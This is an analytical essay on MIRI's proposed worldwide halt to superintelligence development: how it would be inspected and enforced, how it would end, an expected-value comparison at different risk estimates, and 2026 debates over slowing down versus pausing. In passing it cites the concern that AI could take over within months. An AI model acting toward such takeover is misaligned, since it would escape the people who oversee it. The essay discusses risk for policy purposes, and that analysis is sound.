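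Research is harder to monitor. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use their own spies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

At first, the United States and China would run the agreement through a council that decides unanimously, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve every monitored training run. Other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they think the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. This is Yudkowsky's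 2022 argument about restraint, and it is why Scher and colleagues want a worldwide agreement.

Members could use sanctions and visa bans against a country or group that was trying to build superintelligence. As a last resort, they could make narrow cyber or military attacks on its facilities. They would have to publicly explain why they were attacking, limit the harm to others and stop when the project stopped. MIRI has thus kept the most disputed part of the *TIME* article but added rules for it.

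MIRI does not expect governments to accept all this at once, so it suggests that the two countries begin by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and keeping track of their own chips. They would then warn each other about major training runs, test inspection methods together, and negotiate binding limits.

### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues do not specify the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a years-long record of solving the problems they take on, and that experts should agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. They also suggest that governments should have strong controls against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. The agreement provides for a review every three years. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice,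 during which the others could act to ensure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

The halt could also fail if a country refused to join or a member ran a secret project. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders could one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A country that openly broke the agreement might move fast, because data centres would still exist. Destroying the chips and the factories would give the others perhaps a decade to react, but Scher and colleagues thought their milder version balanced benefits and drawbacks better.

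MIRI believed in November 2025 that its draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately. It warned that the agreement would not be enough once an AI could do much of the work of AI research, because governments would then have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, a halt that began now might already need more intrusive controls than those MIRI drafted.

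### The case at 95%, 20% and 2%

Scher and colleagues do not base their proposal on near-certainty. They mention the book's claim, note that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%, and argue that even that risk is unacceptable. They point out that nuclear power regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

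This is a good argument for doing something drastic. To justify a halt in particular, the harm it does has to be smaller than the risk it removes. One harm is that people would miss out on what superintelligence might do for them. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean 200 million preventable deaths. Raising the risk of extinction by about 2.5 percentage points would, on average, also kill 200 million of the eight billion people alive today, so someone who counts only those people should consider the delay equally bad.

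The second cost is the danger of enforcement, including war and the abuse of new government powers. The benefit of adopting the agreement is then roughly

P(it holds) × (share of risk removed × risk − cost of delay) − danger of enforcement.

In the table, an agreement has a 40% chance of holding, halves the risk if it does, and delays superintelligence by ten years. These numbers are all invented. The results are in percentage points of extinction risk, and a minus sign means the halt does more harm than good.

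| Risk without a halt | Enforcement adds 0.1 points | Enforcement adds 1 point | Enforcement adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +17.9 | +17.0 | +13.0 |
| 20% | +2.9 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 2% | −0.7 | −1.6 | −5.6 |

If the chance of AI catastrophe is 95%, a halt is worthwhile even if enforcing it is very dangerous. At 20%, it is worthwhile only if governments can enforce it fairly safely. At 2%, the benefits lost to delay outweigh the reduction in risk, even without counting the dangers of enforcement. People who care mainly about future generations would disregard most of that loss, since ten years is very little compared with the whole future. For them, a halt can be worthwhile even at 2%, provided enforcement adds no more than about 0.4 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe.

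As soon as the *TIME* article came out, readers argued about whether its proposals depended on Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk. One thought risking nuclear war made sense for someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%. Another replied that even a 15% risk of extinction should make people much more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. Both might be right, because bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is far more dangerous than most of what the halt would involve. A third reader mentioned past air strikes on foreign facilities that had not led to war, but conceded that the countries attacked had no nuclear weapons.

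MIRI's critics also worry about authoritarianism, since the agreement would have governments track researchers and concentrate computing power in a few places. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the present course worse. They expect that if a company built a superintelligence that did what it was told, between one and ten people would control it.

A very high estimate of risk can also weaken the case for a halt. Someone may put the risk at 95% because they think alignment is so hard that ten years of extra research would hardly help. The table assumes that a halt removes half the risk, whatever the risk is. If it removed only a tenth, the benefit at 95% with moderately dangerous enforcement would drop from 17 points to 1.8, slightly less than the table's figure for 20%. The case depends on how much of the risk the extra time would remove, so MIRI has to argue for a very long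 halt or for some other use of the time, such as human enhancement.

The estimate matters again when people compare a halt with milder measures. Suppose stricter testing and a modest slowdown have an 80% chance of working as planned. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% might think these measures would remove three-tenths of it, for a gain of 4.8 points, which is better than any result for a halt in that row. Someone who puts it at 95% and thinks present methods are hopeless might expect these measures to remove only a fiftieth, for a gain of 1.5 points. So the call for a halt depends on believing that milder measures would remove little of the risk, not on near-certainty of ruin. MIRI believes this, and gives such high estimates, because it expects ordinary alignment work to fail.

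### People who wanted to slow down without stopping

Many people with lower estimates supported some kind of slowdown in 2026. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the world to be able to buy time if it had to, but did not ask anyone to stop. This is close to MIRI's second-best policy from 2024. If governments would not agree to a moratorium, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to impose one later.

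Dario Amodei, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%, went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He also did not want to lose the benefits of AI, which he expects to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agreed that the race was dangerous but asked why the head of the company winning it should set the pace for everyone.

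*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation that would include outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Amodei still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices. He therefore disagrees with MIRI mainly about how hard alignment is and whether a worldwide halt is possible. If MIRI persuaded him on the first point, Anthropic would by his own account have to stop, because he said it would do so if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

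Amodei's critics thought the slowdown far too small. Anthropic promised not to use each new frontier model for research on more capable AI for the first 14 days after training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposed that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the delays would total 84 days. He compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85.

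Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is not nearly that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate, and he names MIRI's draft as one possible deal. Unlike MIRI, he has a fallback plan, which is to resume development as slowly as possible without losing if China seemed determined to race regardless.

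Paul Christiano, who rejected Yudkowsky's near-certainty in 2022, has also moved closer to MIRI's policy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone below 25%, also supports a global pause. Their positions are evidence that people can want to stop without being nearly certain of ruin.

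They disagree more about whether one company should stop alone. Yudkowsky's 2022 argument implies that this would achieve little, because the other companies would carry on. Alexander objects to campaigns that concentrate on getting one company to stop, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should need a very good reason to continue.

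*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a limited unilateral pause. A company would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead if the attempt failed, but it could define the pause to suit its own teams without waiting for a treaty. This could work only if rivals are willing to respond, which Yudkowsky doubted in 2022. The support for slowing down in 2026 makes such a pause more reasonable to try.

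### Does near-certainty crowd out other work?

The blogger who put the risk at 2.6% still called the situation dire and wanted the world to do much more about it. But he thought Yudkowsky and Soares's book gave readers the wrong strategy, which he summed up as "just try to ban it, everything else is futile". He wanted readers to conclude that alignment research was hugely important and encouraged many of them to look for jobs in it.

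Harms replied in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that he does alignment research at MIRI every day, and that Yudkowsky and Soares agree such research matters a great deal, though they may consider some of it wasteful, insufficient or dangerous. He thinks the real disagreement is whether the present course of safety work is good enough, or whether the world has to slow AI development sharply until researchers like him are "less confused and helpless". He described a global ban as MIRI's greatest hope because it would give alignment research time to catch up.

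This answers the charge that a halt and alignment research are opposed in principle, but it doesn't show how the message affects people choosing a career. One reader of the 2024 update predicted that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. Nobody quoted here has measured whether this happened. MIRI's own priorities shifted considerably. In late 2025 it reported that it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. It expected to spend $2.3 million on research in 2026, mostly on people, and it counted most of its governance work as research.

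In January 2026, months before he called for a slowdown, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling. It also criticised people for demanding extreme action in 2023 and 2024 without the evidence to justify it. The criticism about inevitability does not apply to MIRI, which tells readers that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent the catastrophe. The criticism about evidence does, and MIRI's best answer is that a 10% risk would also justify extreme action.

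MIRI's proposals include partial measures, such as the off switch and the early stages of its draft agreement. But when members of Congress asked what to do, MIRI said it had much more to offer on laws that would deal with the main problem than on laws that would be easier to pass but less useful. That focus is sensible if other organisations work on the easier laws. It would be a mistake for the whole field to adopt it, because many of the people now willing to slow AI down think smaller steps would remove a good deal of the risk.
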